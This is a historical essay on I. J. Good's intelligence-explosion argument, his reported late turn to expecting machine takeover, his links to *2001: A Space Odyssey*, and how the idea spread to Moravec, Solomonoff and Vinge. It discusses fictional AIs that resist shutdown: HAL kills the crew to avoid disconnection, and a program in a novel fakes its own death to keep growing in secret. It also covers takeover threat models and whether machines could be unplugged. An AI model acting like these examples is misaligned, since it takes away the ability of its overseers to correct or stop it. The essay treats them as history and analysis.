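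Good wrote that the machine was necessary for survival, but not that it was sufficient. His position in 1965 looks much like that of a doctor who believes that a patient will die without an operation but that the operation may also kill him. A few pages later he attached the docility proviso to his claim about the last invention, and wrote that the machine's value would be enormous but that he was uncertain whether it would be positive or negative. In another passage that Barrat quotes, Good expected the machines to create social problems but thought that they might solve these, along with the problems "created by microbes and men". He thought people would fear and respect such machines, and perhaps even love them.

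Good's wish in 1965 for an "early" machine is harder to reconcile with his wish in 1959 for a longer transition, so that people could adapt. Both could come true if people started early and the final stages went slowly, but Good gives no reason to expect those stages to go slowly once machines are doing the designing.

### An association for the dangers

Five years later, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) again predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and, according to the abstract, emphasised both its promise and its dangers. He suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers, and hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards. He also considered whether people could simply unplug the machine. The paper appeared in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*,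 and writers on machine superintelligence seem to have overlooked it until 2012.

Good had not given up on cooperation between countries. The paper also proposed "press-button peace", based on computerised international cooperation. But he now expected to wait longer for the machine. Muehlhauser found that Good's forecast had become "c. 1994 ± 10", sixteen years later than the date he gave in the chapter eight years earlier.

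Good was more reassuring in "Ethical Machines", a short paper from 1982. He thought an ultraintelligent machine should be able to read what people had written about ethics, infer one or more consistent ethical systems and work out their consequences. He counted this as one reason not to fear it. The reason is fairly weak, because a machine might work out what an ethical system requires and have no inclination to do it, just as a historian can explain a religion without belonging to it. The machine would still need the aim that Good had asked for in 1959.

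### The biography that nobody read out

Barrat heard of the reversal when he visited Blacksburg, Virginia, after Good's death. He asked Leslie Pendleton, who had become Good's assistant in 1980 and remained a close friend for the rest of his life, whether Good had ever discussed the intelligence explosion. She said that Good had changed his mind about it, but that she would have to look through his papers before she could say more.

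In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him to provide a biography as part of his acceptance speech. He submitted a playful one written in the third person, but no one read it aloud at the ceremony. Pendleton remembered the occasion on Barrat's last day in town. She gave him a copy of the biography, along with some other papers he had requested, and he published a passage from it in *Our Final Invention* in 2013.

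In that passage Good quotes the opening sentence of the 1965 paper and says he wrote it during the Cold War. He "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thinks that international competition means "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and that "we are lemmings". Then he repeats his old remark about the deus ex machina.

Taken literally, Good's correction that "the extinction of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine" would mean that people can't die out unless they build one. He presumably meant that building the machine would lead to extinction. He also wrote "suspects", which is much weaker than the "unquestionably" he had used for the intelligence explosion.

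### One document and one reporter

Barrat's excerpt seems to be the only published text of this passage, so we have to rely on his transcription. He is careless with biographical facts. Besides the mistakes about Good's birth year and Bletchley Park, he says Good was eighty-two when he received the award, but Good was eighty-one until December of that year. These errors are all in Barrat's own narration, though, so he may still have copied the typed page correctly.

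Barrat's quotations are a better test, because some of them can be compared with the originals. The opening sentence of the 1965 paper and the remark about the deus ex machina both match, apart from a hyphen. His quotation from the 1962 chapter is nearly right, but he adds a "they" and replaces the words "properly 'motivated'" with dots. Those words are Good's condition for the machines to give useful advice. So Barrat is probably reliable on Good's wording, but less reliable in what he leaves out. His extract from the biography also has an omission, between the title of the 1965 paper and the words about how it began.

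Barrat had a reason to like what he found. His book is subtitled *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, and he ends the story by saying that he and Good now had something important in common. Still, he is unlikely to have made the passage up, because he names Pendleton, who worked at Virginia Tech and could have contradicted him. Her recollection gives the document some support, since Barrat says she told him about the change of mind before she found the biography. But she may have been remembering the biography itself, and Barrat is also our source for what she said.

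Good's tone also makes the line about lemmings hard to interpret. He was fond of solemn jokes, and once offered a "quarter-baked idea" that God provides more coincidences to people who doubt Her existence. The lemmings line could be in the same spirit. But he gives a serious reason for thinking that machines will take over, international competition, which he would hardly have needed if he were only being playful at an awards dinner.

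Virginia Tech's reissue of the 1965 paper as a technical report in March 2005 is weak evidence that Good hadn't changed his mind. The abstract still begins with the sentence about survival, and Good could have asked for a change, since Virginia Tech dates his death to April 2009. But the abstract consists of sentences from the original paper, and the catalogue record describes the report as a reprint and gives no indication that he reviewed it.

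The unchanged reprint is very weak evidence that Good still believed the sentence, by his own measure, the weight of evidence. Suppose the sentence had a 95 per cent chance of appearing unchanged if he still believed it, and a 90 per cent chance if he didn't, because people seldom rewrite a reprint. The Bayes factor is then about 1.06, or a little over 0.2 decibans. At Bletchley Park, Good rounded to the nearest half deciban, so he would have recorded this as zero.

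The complete biography would be much better evidence. Barrat thinks that probably only Pendleton knew it existed, but Good had submitted it, so somebody at the IEEE Computer Society presumably received a copy. Another possible trace is an unpublished "Technical Report 98-11" from Virginia Tech's statistics department, which is in Muehlhauser's list of sources. The number fits 1998, but Muehlhauser gives neither an author nor a title, so it may be something else.

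Good's own record of his work, *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* (Good, 2003), is another place to look. It has abbreviations for informal papers as well as journal articles, so he might have included a biographical note. The note would be hard to find among the 2,279 entries counted by the compiler of a bibliography on Netlib, an online repository of mathematical software.

### How much of a reversal was it?

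If Barrat's text is right, Good did change his mind. By 1998 he suspected that extermination, which he had named as a possible outcome almost forty years earlier, would actually happen, and he no longer thought people could prevent the machines from taking over. That is a large change from 1959, when he thought the important thing was to give machines the right aim, and from 1965, when he at least hoped that the first one would be docile.

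Good changed his mind most sharply about governments. In 1962 he imagined the American and Russian machines settling their countries' rivalry by joining together, and in 1970 he still had hopes for computerised cooperation. By 1998 he thought international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines. He doesn't explain why in the passage that Barrat prints, but his argument was probably that each country would rather risk building a machine it didn't fully control than let a rival build one first.

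Some of the change could also have come from the end of the Cold War, which Good mentions himself. Suppose someone in 1965 thought that humanity had a 50 per cent chance of destroying itself without an ultraintelligent machine, and that the machine would remove this danger but had a 30 per cent chance of destroying humanity itself. Building it would raise the chance of survival from 50 to 70 per cent. If the danger of self-destruction later fell to 10 per cent, building the machine would lower the chance of survival from 90 to 70 per cent. The same person would now oppose the project without having changed his opinion of the machine. This can't be the whole explanation for Good, because his belief that people cannot stop the machines is a separate matter. But it does make his new sentence weaker evidence that he had come to think the old one foolish.

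Pendleton told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, but nothing in the published passage suggests that Good had stopped expecting one.

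## What did Good contribute to 2001: A Space Odyssey?

In 1966 the makers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* filmed an interview with Good, who was then at Oxford, but the director, Stanley Kubrick, dropped it before the film opened in April 1968. Kubrick wrote the film with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. Much of it takes place on a spaceship bound for Jupiter, where a talking computer called HAL 9000 turns on the crew. Good is also reputed to have been one of Kubrick's scientific advisers, but it is much harder to find out what advice he gave.

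### Adviser or interviewee?

According to Virginia Tech's obituary, Good went to Hollywood briefly in 1967 to advise Kubrick on scientific issues. The university's Special Collections department, which keeps his papers, gives a slightly different account in a blog post, placing the consulting before he moved to the United States in July of that year.

Both could be true if Good made the trip in the first half of 1967, but Hollywood is an odd place to have met Kubrick then. Kohler, who interviewed Kubrick for the magazine *EYE* a few days after the film opened, wrote that he lived wherever he was filming, which for about six years had been England. Kubrick told him that he had shot the scenes with actors in four and a half months and then spent a year and a half on the special effects. The film opened in April 1968, so the actors had probably finished by about October 1966, and an adviser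 who first turned up in 1967 would have been too late to affect their scenes. The obituary may have used "Hollywood" to mean the film business. It is still unclear whether Good ever visited the set in England.

The Telegraph's *Professor Jack Good* is more specific, saying that he advised Kubrick on "the computer with a mind of its own". This may be right, but Good's advice may instead have consisted mostly of the filmed interview, and obituary writers may later have described him as a consultant.

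Kubrick was looking for somebody like Good in 1965. Cinephilia & Beyond's *We are badly in need of a mad computer expert* takes its title from a memo Kubrick sent on 22 September that year to Roger Caras, the vice-president of his production company. The memo does not name Good, but the search may have led to him, since Good's paper came out the same year and Caras later conducted the filmed interviews.

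Spartacus Educational's *Jack Good* goes further and lists the 1965 paper among Kubrick's reasons for hiring him. The same page says Good moved to the United States in 1959, eight years too early, so it is not a strong source. The claim is still plausible, because Kubrick would have had few other reasons to pick him. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) explains that Good did not reveal until 1976 that he had been Turing's assistant during the war, and that anyone from Bletchley Park was supposed to say they had worked in the Foreign Office. But Kubrick could have come across Good's publications on intelligent machines, or his talks on BBC radio, which a biography on the University of St Andrews website mentions.

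### The abandoned prologue

Kubrick planned to open the film with ten minutes of experts talking about extraterrestrial life. His assistant Anthony Frewin told Barnes (2005), in *2001 The Secrets of Kubrick's Classic*, a report for the *Independent on Sunday*, that science fiction films at the time were mostly about bug-eyed monsters, and that Kubrick wanted audiences to know that serious scientists took the subject seriously. According to Hunt (2006), in *Are We Alone?*, Kubrick sent Caras around the world with a 35mm camera. The people Caras filmed didn't need to visit the set.

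The footage has disappeared, but Frewin found typed transcripts of the interviews with all twenty-one scientists, including Good, and published them in 2005 as *Are We Alone?*. Barnes reports that Good suggested that telepathic communication could be the next stage in human evolution and that computers might have personality traits. Good was eighty-eight by then and stood by what he had said. He told the newspaper, "My Windows 98 computer tells lies and often forces me to shut down improperly", and added that people would call such behaviour neurotic in a human.

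Barnes thinks that Kubrick accepted the idea about telepathy, because the human body becomes redundant at the end of the film, but the resemblance is slight. Kubrick told Kohler that the surviving astronaut, Bowman, meets godlike creatures of pure energy who have transcended matter, and is reborn as a superbeing. Clarke, who co-wrote the film, is a more obvious possible source for this ending than Good, because his novel *Childhood's End* (1953) had already ended with human children leaving their bodies behind and merging into a vast collective mind.

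The remark about personality sounds more like a source for HAL, but other interviewees said similar things. Jerome Agel's *The Making of Kubrick's 2001* (1970) includes edited transcripts from eleven of them, though not from Good, and the website Scraps from the Loft reproduces these transcripts. Gerald Feinberg, a physicist at Columbia University, suspected that machines' mental diseases might be easier to treat than people's, and imagined one computer acting as psychiatrist to another. F. C. Durant of the Smithsonian Institution reasoned that machines able to feel pain and pleasure might become upset or develop neuroses.

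Caras probably asked Good, Feinberg and Durant about disturbed machines because Kubrick already had a computer's breakdown in his story. The interviews were about extraterrestrial life, and it would be a strange coincidence if all three men had raised the subject unprompted. By 31 August 1966 Kubrick was worried enough to ask Caras whether IBM, which was advising him on HAL, knew what the computer did in the film.

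Feinberg also said, "I would hope that the superintelligent machine isn't literally mankind's last invention," which sounds like a reply to Good. The word "literally" suggests that somebody had just put the phrase "last invention" to him. Either he knew Good's paper, which was only a year old, or Caras had picked up the phrase from Good or from someone who had read him. This is only an inference from one sentence, but it is some of the best evidence that Good's argument, and not just his name, reached the people making the film.

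Feinberg wasn't very worried. He thought that machines, even superintelligent ones, had no motives of their own, and that people would presumably have to supply them. If the machines then improved themselves or invented new things, the results would be "as much our inventions as theirs". Good had assumed much the same in his 1959 lecture. But people can supply a motive without foreseeing what a machine will do with it, as they do when they give HAL its orders.

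Frewin told Barnes that Kubrick cut the prologue because the film kept getting longer. According to Agel, Kubrick himself said he decided against it after the first screening for MGM's executives. Good would have had only a small part anyway, since ten minutes shared equally among twenty-one people would have given each of them less than half a minute.

### "Minsky and Good"

Clarke named Good in his novel of the same name, also published in 1968. IEEE Computer Society quotes the passage, which explains how people came to build HAL. In it, "Minsky and Good" show in the 1980s how to generate neural networks automatically, in accordance with any learning program. Engineers can then grow artificial brains much as a human brain develops.

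Minsky is Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence who set up the AI laboratory at MIT. Clarke invented the joint research, but he had some basis for it, since Good's design centred on a very large neural network and Minsky had built an early neural network simulator. Minsky is still a slightly odd choice, because in 1969 he and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, best known for setting out what simple neural networks could not do.

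Clarke's network is generated automatically, or "self replicated", whereas in Good's 1965 design people build the network and experience then changes the strengths of its connections. The closest idea in Good's paper is a machine that designs better machines, but that happens only after somebody has built an ultraintelligent one. In the novel, people use automatic generation to get an intelligent machine in the first place.

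Good later wished that Clarke had written "1990s" instead of "1980s". That would have agreed better with his own 1970 forecast of about 1994.

The novel makes Minsky and Good look like collaborators, but Minsky's work for Kubrick is easier to establish. In a recording, *Advising Stanley Kubrick on "2001: A Space Odyssey"*, Minsky recalled Kubrick asking whether computers would be able to speak coherently by 2001. He replied that their voices would be very good by then, but that he doubted they would understand what they were saying very well. Kubrick evidently preferred to show a computer that understood everything. Neural's archive entry for *HAL's Legacy*, David Stork's collection of essays on the film's computer, lists an interview with Minsky titled "Scientist on the Set".

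Minsky also said that Kubrick didn't really tell him anything about the story and only wanted to get the background right. If Kubrick was as secretive with Good, Good may have talked about computers with personalities without knowing that the film's computer would kill the crew.

Good's and Minsky's roles are easy to confuse because Minsky may also have given an interview for the prologue. *Fiction's Most Realistic Vision of Our Astrobiological Future?* (2009) lists him among the interviewees.

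### HAL and the ultraintelligent machine

Kubrick picked up Good's vocabulary. He told Kohler that there wasn't much in the film's technology to question, and that "the only question was really the concept of the ultra-intelligent machine". Apart from the hyphen, this is the term Good had used in his paper three years earlier. Kubrick could have got it from Good himself, or from Clarke, who cited Good in his non-fiction.

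Kubrick added that computer experts generally agreed about the concept, but he may have been overstating their agreement. Minsky's doubts about understanding don't fit well with it, at least if the machine was supposed to exist by 2001. The physicist Freeman Dyson, also interviewed for the prologue, didn't believe that electronic machinery would go much further than it already had. He expected machines made of biological materials to do much better. Dyson wasn't a computer expert, though, so Kubrick may not have been counting him.

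HAL also falls well short of Good's definition. The Los Angeles Times (1997) describes HAL as intelligent enough to run a spaceship and converse on any topic, and in the film it beats one of the astronauts at chess. But when Bowman is locked outside the ship without his helmet, he gets back in through the emergency airlock, which an ultraintelligent machine would presumably have anticipated.

There is no intelligence explosion either. HAL doesn't design a better computer or try to improve itself. Its twin on Earth is another 9000 and no cleverer. Garfinkel wrote in *Wired* in 1997 that Clarke and Kubrick tried to make HAL as advanced as they thought a computer could be in 2001. They were imagining one very capable machine at a fixed level, while Good's argument starts with such a machine and goes on to the better ones it could design.

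The film does show a machine failing Good's proviso that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. HAL learns by reading the astronauts' lips that they may disconnect it, says nothing, and kills four of the crew. HAL is not ultraintelligent, so the danger of losing control does not depend on an intelligence explosion. An explosion would make matters worse because there would be less chance of correcting the mistake.

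Kubrick declined to tell Kohler why HAL rebels. The Los Angeles Times attributes the rebellion to HAL's programming, which required the computer to lie to the crew about the mission's purpose. If so, HAL is a counterexample to Feinberg's reassurance, because its motives come from people who gave it conflicting instructions. Good recommended in 1959 that machines be given the aim of serving human beings, but this would have required some way to decide which human beings to serve and which of their instructions came first.

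HAL's wish to stay switched on has a closer parallel in Good's work, the machine that won't design a successor for fear of losing its job. HAL also fears being replaced, in a sense, but it responds by killing the people who might replace it, a danger that Good had left out.

In the film, Bowman stops the computer HAL as a last resort by disconnecting its higher functions one by one. Two years after the film's release, Good considered in print whether people could unplug an ultraintelligent machine. He may have been thinking of HAL, though the question is obvious enough without the film. The film is more reassuring than it should be, because an ultraintelligent machine, as Good defined it, would be far better than HAL at anticipating the attempt.

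As Bowman disconnects it, HAL remembers the instructor who taught it a song, which fits Good's plan for a human teacher. But Turing had proposed in 1950 that people might build a machine like a child's mind and educate it, so Kubrick and Clarke could have found the idea in several places. HAL's neuroses and neural networks are also hard to trace to Good. Virginia Tech's archivists write that HAL "presumably owed much to the mind of Jack Good", and they are right to qualify the claim. Apart from the phrase "ultra-intelligent machine", which Kubrick used in an interview about the film, it is hard to identify anything he probably got from Good.

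Kubrick did think about minds that no longer need biological bodies, but he associated them with the aliens. He suggested to Playboy (1968) that they might have become "immortal machine entities". In that story a living species turns itself into machines, whereas Good described machines that surpass the people who built them.

### Did the film bring readers to the paper?

The film and novel probably led few people directly to Good's argument. Audiences never saw his interview, Agel left it out of his book, and Frewin's transcripts did not appear until 2005. Clarke's sentence gives only Good's surname, which is also a common adjective, and attaches it to imaginary research on neural networks, so nothing in it would lead a reader to a paper about an intelligence explosion.

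The film may have helped indirectly by making Good more interesting to journalists. Author Wars' *I. J. Good* lists an interview with him by Christopher Evans in the January 1979 issue of *Omni*, a magazine of science and science fiction. According to Virginia Tech's archivists, the conversation covered precognition, chess computers and extraterrestrials before settling on the consequences of ultraintelligent machines. The interview would have introduced the subject to far more people than *Advances in Computers* did. But the story of Bletchley Park was also coming out by 1979, and Good's codebreaking with Turing would probably have been enough to get him an interview without the film.

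## Was Good's argument forgotten between 1965 and 1993?

Good's argument stayed in circulation between 1965 and 1993, but very few AI researchers discussed it in print. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) begin a chapter on the intelligence explosion with a list of earlier discussions. Between Good's 1965 paper and Vinge's 1993 essay, the list has two later papers by Good and one work each by the mathematician John von Neumann, Marvin Minsky and Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI. Von Neumann's entry is a set of lectures published in 1966, nine years after his death.

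A list of academic sources misses the argument's appearances in popular books, novels and passing remarks, only some of which name Good. A writer who doesn't name him may have read him, but could also have reached the idea another way. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline, quotes von Neumann's 1949 remark that above a critical size the building of automata by other automata "can become explosive", with each one producing others more complex than itself.

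### A reader before publication

Before the paper appeared, Howard Campaigne, a mathematician at the US National Security Agency, credited Good by name with the line about the last invention. In *Time Is*, a talk he gave on 16 September 1964, Campaigne (1964) went through the five abilities that Minsky thought any thinking machine would need: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. He supposed that learning had no limit, and said that the machine would then be "the last invention man will ever have to make".

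Campaigne probably got this from a draft of Good's paper. His bibliography lists a piece by Good dated May 1963, with a title that starts with the subassembly theory and ends with "the Economical Construction of an Ultra-Intelligent Machine". Good had finished a draft of his paper in April 1963, so this piece was almost certainly a version of it and not a separate work on memory. Campaigne could easily have obtained it, because Good was then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for Campaigne's agency.

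Campaigne had already changed the argument. In Good's version, people can stop inventing because the machine designs better machines. Campaigne instead said that a machine that could learn without limit "would solve all of our problems", so one machine would be enough, and it wouldn't need to design anything. He noticed the premise that Good left unstated, since he asked why learning should be limited, but he didn't try to answer. He also left out Good's proviso that the machine be docile. He said that people had to build a thinking machine if they could, as "a matter of self-respect", just as they had had to climb Everest.

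### Readers outside computing

Good also wrote for a wider public, publishing an article called "Logic of Man and Machine" in *New Scientist* in 1965. According to Toon (2016), in *Can machines become more intelligent than man?*, Good was responding to the common view that a machine could never be as intelligent as a human. He argued, in Toon's summary, that human intelligence has limits and that a machine could eventually match or exceed it. Toon doesn't mention machines designing better machines, so the article may have included only the first half of Good's argument.

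Two popular writers knew more of Good's argument. Arthur C. Clarke named Good in the novel *2001* and also cited him in his non-fiction. Christopher Evans, a British psychologist who worked on computers, discussed ultraintelligent machines with Good for the January 1979 *Omni* interview. That same year Evans published *The Mighty Micro*, a popular book that told British readers what cheap microprocessors would do to society.

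The clearest evidence of an ordinary reader of Good's paper is from 1974. Muehlhauser's timeline quotes an article by Julius Lukasiewicz, "The Ignorance Explosion", which states that "the survival of man may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". This is the first sentence of Good's paper with "may depend" in place of "depends", which is too close to be a coincidence. Lukasiewicz added that the machine might instead take over and make the human race redundant. Good did not suggest changing "survival" to "extinction" until 1998.

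Other writers reached similar conclusions by a different route. The timeline quotes a 1966 work by Cade, who argued that any nation able to build a superhuman machine would have to let it make major decisions, because restricting its information would make its advice worse. A nation led by such a machine would quickly dominate the others, so someone would eventually build one, and the world would end up under a single central authority. In the quoted passage, machines gain power because governments compete, without any machine having to design another.

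Novelists also used the idea, though they could have arrived at it without reading Good. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), American and Soviet defence computers link up and take control of the world. Good had imagined much the same merger in 1962, but thought it would be a good thing. The computer program in Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) learns to break into other computers, finds ways to make itself more intelligent, and fakes its own death so it can keep growing in secret.

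### Moravec's cloud of dust

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford's AI laboratory, came closest to Good's argument without mentioning him. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) expected large numbers of cheap machines to work as programmers and engineers, improving their own software and hardware. Each generation would be smarter and cheaper than the last. Once machines were more intelligent than people, they would apply their discoveries "to making themselves smarter still" and then "explode into the universe, leaving us behind in a figurative cloud of dust".

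The explosion Moravec described was the physical spread of machines through space, starting with robot factories in the asteroids that built more robot factories. It differs from Good's intelligence explosion, though the passage sounds like Good's claim that human intelligence would be left far behind. Moravec's argument also started differently, with an estimate that a human brain was about a million times as powerful as a typical computer of the day. He noted that the cost of computing had been falling by a factor of ten every five years, and concluded that a ten-million-dollar computer could match a brain by the start of the twenty-first century.

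Moravec could reach his conclusion from falling prices and machines that build machines, so there is no particular reason to think he got it from Good. He may have heard the idea second-hand, but their shared picture of humans being left behind is weak evidence for that, because it is an obvious way to describe machines overtaking people.

The two men also wanted different things from the machines. Moravec thought that intelligent machines threatened our existence but that we had to build them anyway, because a society that refused would fall behind its competitors, and a culture that stopped growing would eventually meet a virus or an asteroid it couldn't handle. Muehlhauser's timeline dates this argument to Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, but most of the passage it quotes was already in the 1978 essay. Good had said something similar in his opening sentence of 1965, but about the survival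 of man. For Moravec it was enough that the culture survived. The machines would carry the information in our minds and genes, and could recreate a human community "if an appropriate circumstance ever arose". Individuals who didn't want to be left behind could move their minds into computers. Moravec therefore had little use for a condition that the machines stay docile.

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about building things molecule by molecule, also took superhuman machines seriously. Vinge later disputed its suggestion that people could keep such machines confined. Moravec and Drexler did much to spread the idea of runaway machine intelligence in the 1980s. A reader of Moravec's essay could pick up nearly all of that idea without coming across Good's name.

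### Solomonoff's infinity

Ray Solomonoff was at Dartmouth College in 1956 when the field of artificial intelligence got its name. According to Grace Solomonoff's biography of him in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), he invented algorithmic probability, a general theory of prediction, in 1960 and championed probability in AI during the decades when it was unpopular.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, listed milestones that the field had yet to reach. They included a general theory of problem solving, a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, a machine about as capable as a person, one about as capable as the entire computer science community, and, last, one many times more capable than that community. He wrote equations to estimate how long the final step would take.

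Computer scientists make computing cheaper. Solomonoff assumed that the human ones doubled the computing power that a dollar could buy every four years. If machines can do the same work, then cheaper computing buys more artificial computer scientists, who make computing cheaper still. He used three quantities:

- *c* is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and equals 1 at the start.
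- *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, and also equals 1 at the start.
- *R* is the rate of spending on machines. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting prices buys as much capacity as the whole human community has.

The community grows at a rate that depends on the spending and on what a dollar buys:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

The proportional rate at which computing gets cheaper depends on the size of the community:

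d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

Solomonoff set *A* to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community of constant size 1 would double *x* every four years. Putting the two equations together gives:

d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2

The *c*² makes this an explosion. In ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Here, once *c* is large, a community twice as big grows four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, and *c* reaches infinity on a definite date. Solomonoff gave the wait as 4.62 years if *R* is 1, 11.11 years if *R* is 0.1 and 21.51 years if *R* is 0.01. (Solving the equation exactly gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4.) Cutting the spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

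Solomonoff thought the middle case was realistic. In 1985, hardware with the power of a human brain might cost ten million dollars, so ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about 100 million after forty years, and spending ten million a year would make *R* equal to 0.1. On these figures the infinity would arrive in about 2036, if somebody had worked out how to program the machines by then. Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity, because infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped working. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years to 2036.

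Good's argument starts with a machine that surpasses every human at everything, while Solomonoff's starts with machines that are only about as good as people. This gives Solomonoff a better answer to Bowden's objection that it is easier to make human brains by having children. Training the first machine would be very expensive, but the next would need only a copy of its memory. Solomonoff therefore doesn't need Good's guess that an ultraintelligent machine would cost only twice as much as an ordinary one.

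Solomonoff's equations describe a growing number of machines at falling prices, but not machines getting cleverer. He partly made up for this in an afterthought to the paper, where he reasoned that the parts of one large machine could share everything they knew, while human scientists have to explain themselves in words. A machine with many times the capacity of one person would therefore get far more done than the same capacity divided among separate people.

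The equations are most useful for making explicit Good's unstated premise that improvements keep coming. In Solomonoff's model, this is the assumption that *A* stays constant however cheap computing has already become. Solomonoff saw that his argument depended on this assumption. He wrote that several promising technologies were on the horizon, but that for those nobody had discovered yet "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

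The result depends heavily on this faith. If each doubling of what a dollar buys takes twice as much research as the previous one, the second equation becomes d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*/*x*, and the growth becomes an ordinary exponential that never reaches infinity. With *R* at 0.1, the community of computer scientists would be a little under four times its original size after eleven years, which is a big change but not an explosion.

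Solomonoff worried mainly about people's ability to cope with such rapid change. He asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, nuclear weapons, lasers, computers and the rest of the past century's advances all arriving in a single year. He hoped the machines would explain each new technology and predict its social effects, and he suggested giving them "ethical guidelines" for cases where publishing a prediction would help make it come true. Good had added the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, but Solomonoff never considered that the machines might refuse to help.

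Solomonoff's paper doesn't mention Good. Solomonoff could easily have known of him, since Campaigne's 1964 bibliography listed three of Solomonoff's papers as well as Good's draft, and few people were working on probability and intelligent machines. But even if he had read Good, he worked out the argument himself. Nothing in his equations comes from Good's paper, and he began from the price of computing, while Good began from a definition.

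### What AI researchers asked instead

Most AI researchers never discussed an intelligence explosion in print, but some did think about machines taking over. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Donald Michie, who ran the Department of Machine Intelligence at Edinburgh, reported on a poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists in or near the field. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial" and a few chose "overwhelming".

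In Michie's 1972 poll, nearly half of the experts who answered called the danger substantial or worse. The poll also asked how soon computers would reach the level of an adult human, but the article doesn't discuss whether such computers would go on to design better ones. It describes a more familiar danger, in which city dwellers come to depend on traffic, banking and hospital networks that nobody fully understands. The suggested remedies include auditing computer programs and writing other programs to help people understand them.

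Michie had worked with Good at Bletchley Park, so he probably knew Good's views, but his article neither mentions nor cites Good. The simplest explanation is that Michie was concerned with more immediate problems. He pointed out that a computer could guide Apollo to the Moon and back more easily than it could go to the tobacconist's, a trip on which the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked. He thought the least understood ability was generalising from experience. Campaigne had called induction "the $64 question" in 1964, and it was still unsolved nine years later.

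A few researchers tried to get programs to improve themselves. Solomonoff mentions that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to make their General Problem Solver improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did well in several areas but failed to devise good rules of thumb for its own use, though Lenat was still optimistic. These failures are little evidence for or against Good's argument, which was about a machine much cleverer than Lenat. But they can't have encouraged anyone to think that an explosion was close.

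### What citations can't tell us

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counts 312 works that cite Good's 1965 paper. This total doesn't help much in judging whether people forgot the argument, because it doesn't show when the citing works were published. Crossref also covers older literature poorly, so citations from the 1960s and 1970s are the most likely to be missing. Even a full count by decade wouldn't show how many people cited the paper for its argument about ultraintelligent machines, since someone who cited it in 1970 could well have been interested only in its theory of memory.

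Later histories can make the argument's influence look more continuous than it was. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on the existential dangers of AI, calls Good's 1965 paper "seminal" and credits it with the first statement of the intelligence explosion, though Good had published the idea in 1959. The paper could be seminal without having been influential throughout the intervening years, because the field didn't exist until decades after it came out.

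### Why so few researchers took it up

Specialists seem to have ignored Good's paper even though it appeared in *Advances in Computers*, a series meant for them. The series was expensive and specialized, which would explain why the general public missed the paper, but not why specialists did. Good also made versions of the argument in an IBM lecture, a book of speculations and an environmental journal, so anyone who wanted to know what he thought had plenty of opportunities to find out.

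The decline of research on neural networks probably reduced the readership of Good's paper. Good's machine was a neural network, and by the early 1970s such networks were out of fashion. The programs in Michie's survey play games, prove theorems, analyse pictures and identify chemicals, mostly by searching through possibilities using knowledge that people supplied. A student learning to write such programs had no reason to read a paper about groups of neurons.

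The field's falling ambitions explain more. Muehlhauser, who read several histories of AI for his 2016 review, got the impression that some of the earliest researchers thought human-level machines might take only a couple of decades. When that didn't happen, it became embarrassing to talk about machines far beyond human level. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill published a damaging report on the field for Britain's Science Research Council. Funding returned in the 1980s, but for expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow problem. Solomonoff complained that their commercial success had "lured many bright graduate students away from general theory".

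But disappointment can't explain the silence, because ambitions were still high in 1965, when Good was already puzzled that people made his point "so seldom outside of science fiction". The association with science fiction can explain it, since it was there from the start and grew stronger as the forecasts failed. Researchers who wanted grants had good reason to avoid a subject that sounded like *Colossus*. Minsky was famous enough not to care, but even his entry in Muehlhauser and Salamon's list is an afterword to a science fiction story, Vinge's "True Names". In *The coming technological singularity*, Vinge admits that AI enthusiasts had been predicting superhuman machines for thirty years, and gives a range of dates for his own forecast to avoid being accused of the same thing.

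The argument therefore never properly entered AI research, but it survived among popular science writers, novelists and a few independent-minded scientists. People remembered the idea better than Good's name. By the mid-1980s, someone who read *Omni* and a lot of science fiction was more likely to have come across the intelligence explosion than a graduate student building expert systems was.

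## How did Vernor Vinge come to Good's argument, and what did he change?

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He had been writing about superhuman intelligence since the 1960s, and he seems to have found Good's paper late, when he looked for people who had thought of the idea before him. In 1993 he quoted Good's famous paragraph in an essay that spread widely on the early web, and many people probably first read Good there.

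### Stories first

Vinge began with the idea of using technology to make minds smarter, and took up machines that design machines later. The first story he sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!", appeared in the magazine *Analog* in March 1966. He told the interviewer Blaschke in 2003 that it was about intelligence amplification, which means improving an existing intellect instead of building a separate one, and that the ending mentioned some of the consequences. Good's paper is an unlikely source for the story, because it had come out only the year before, in a series for computing specialists.

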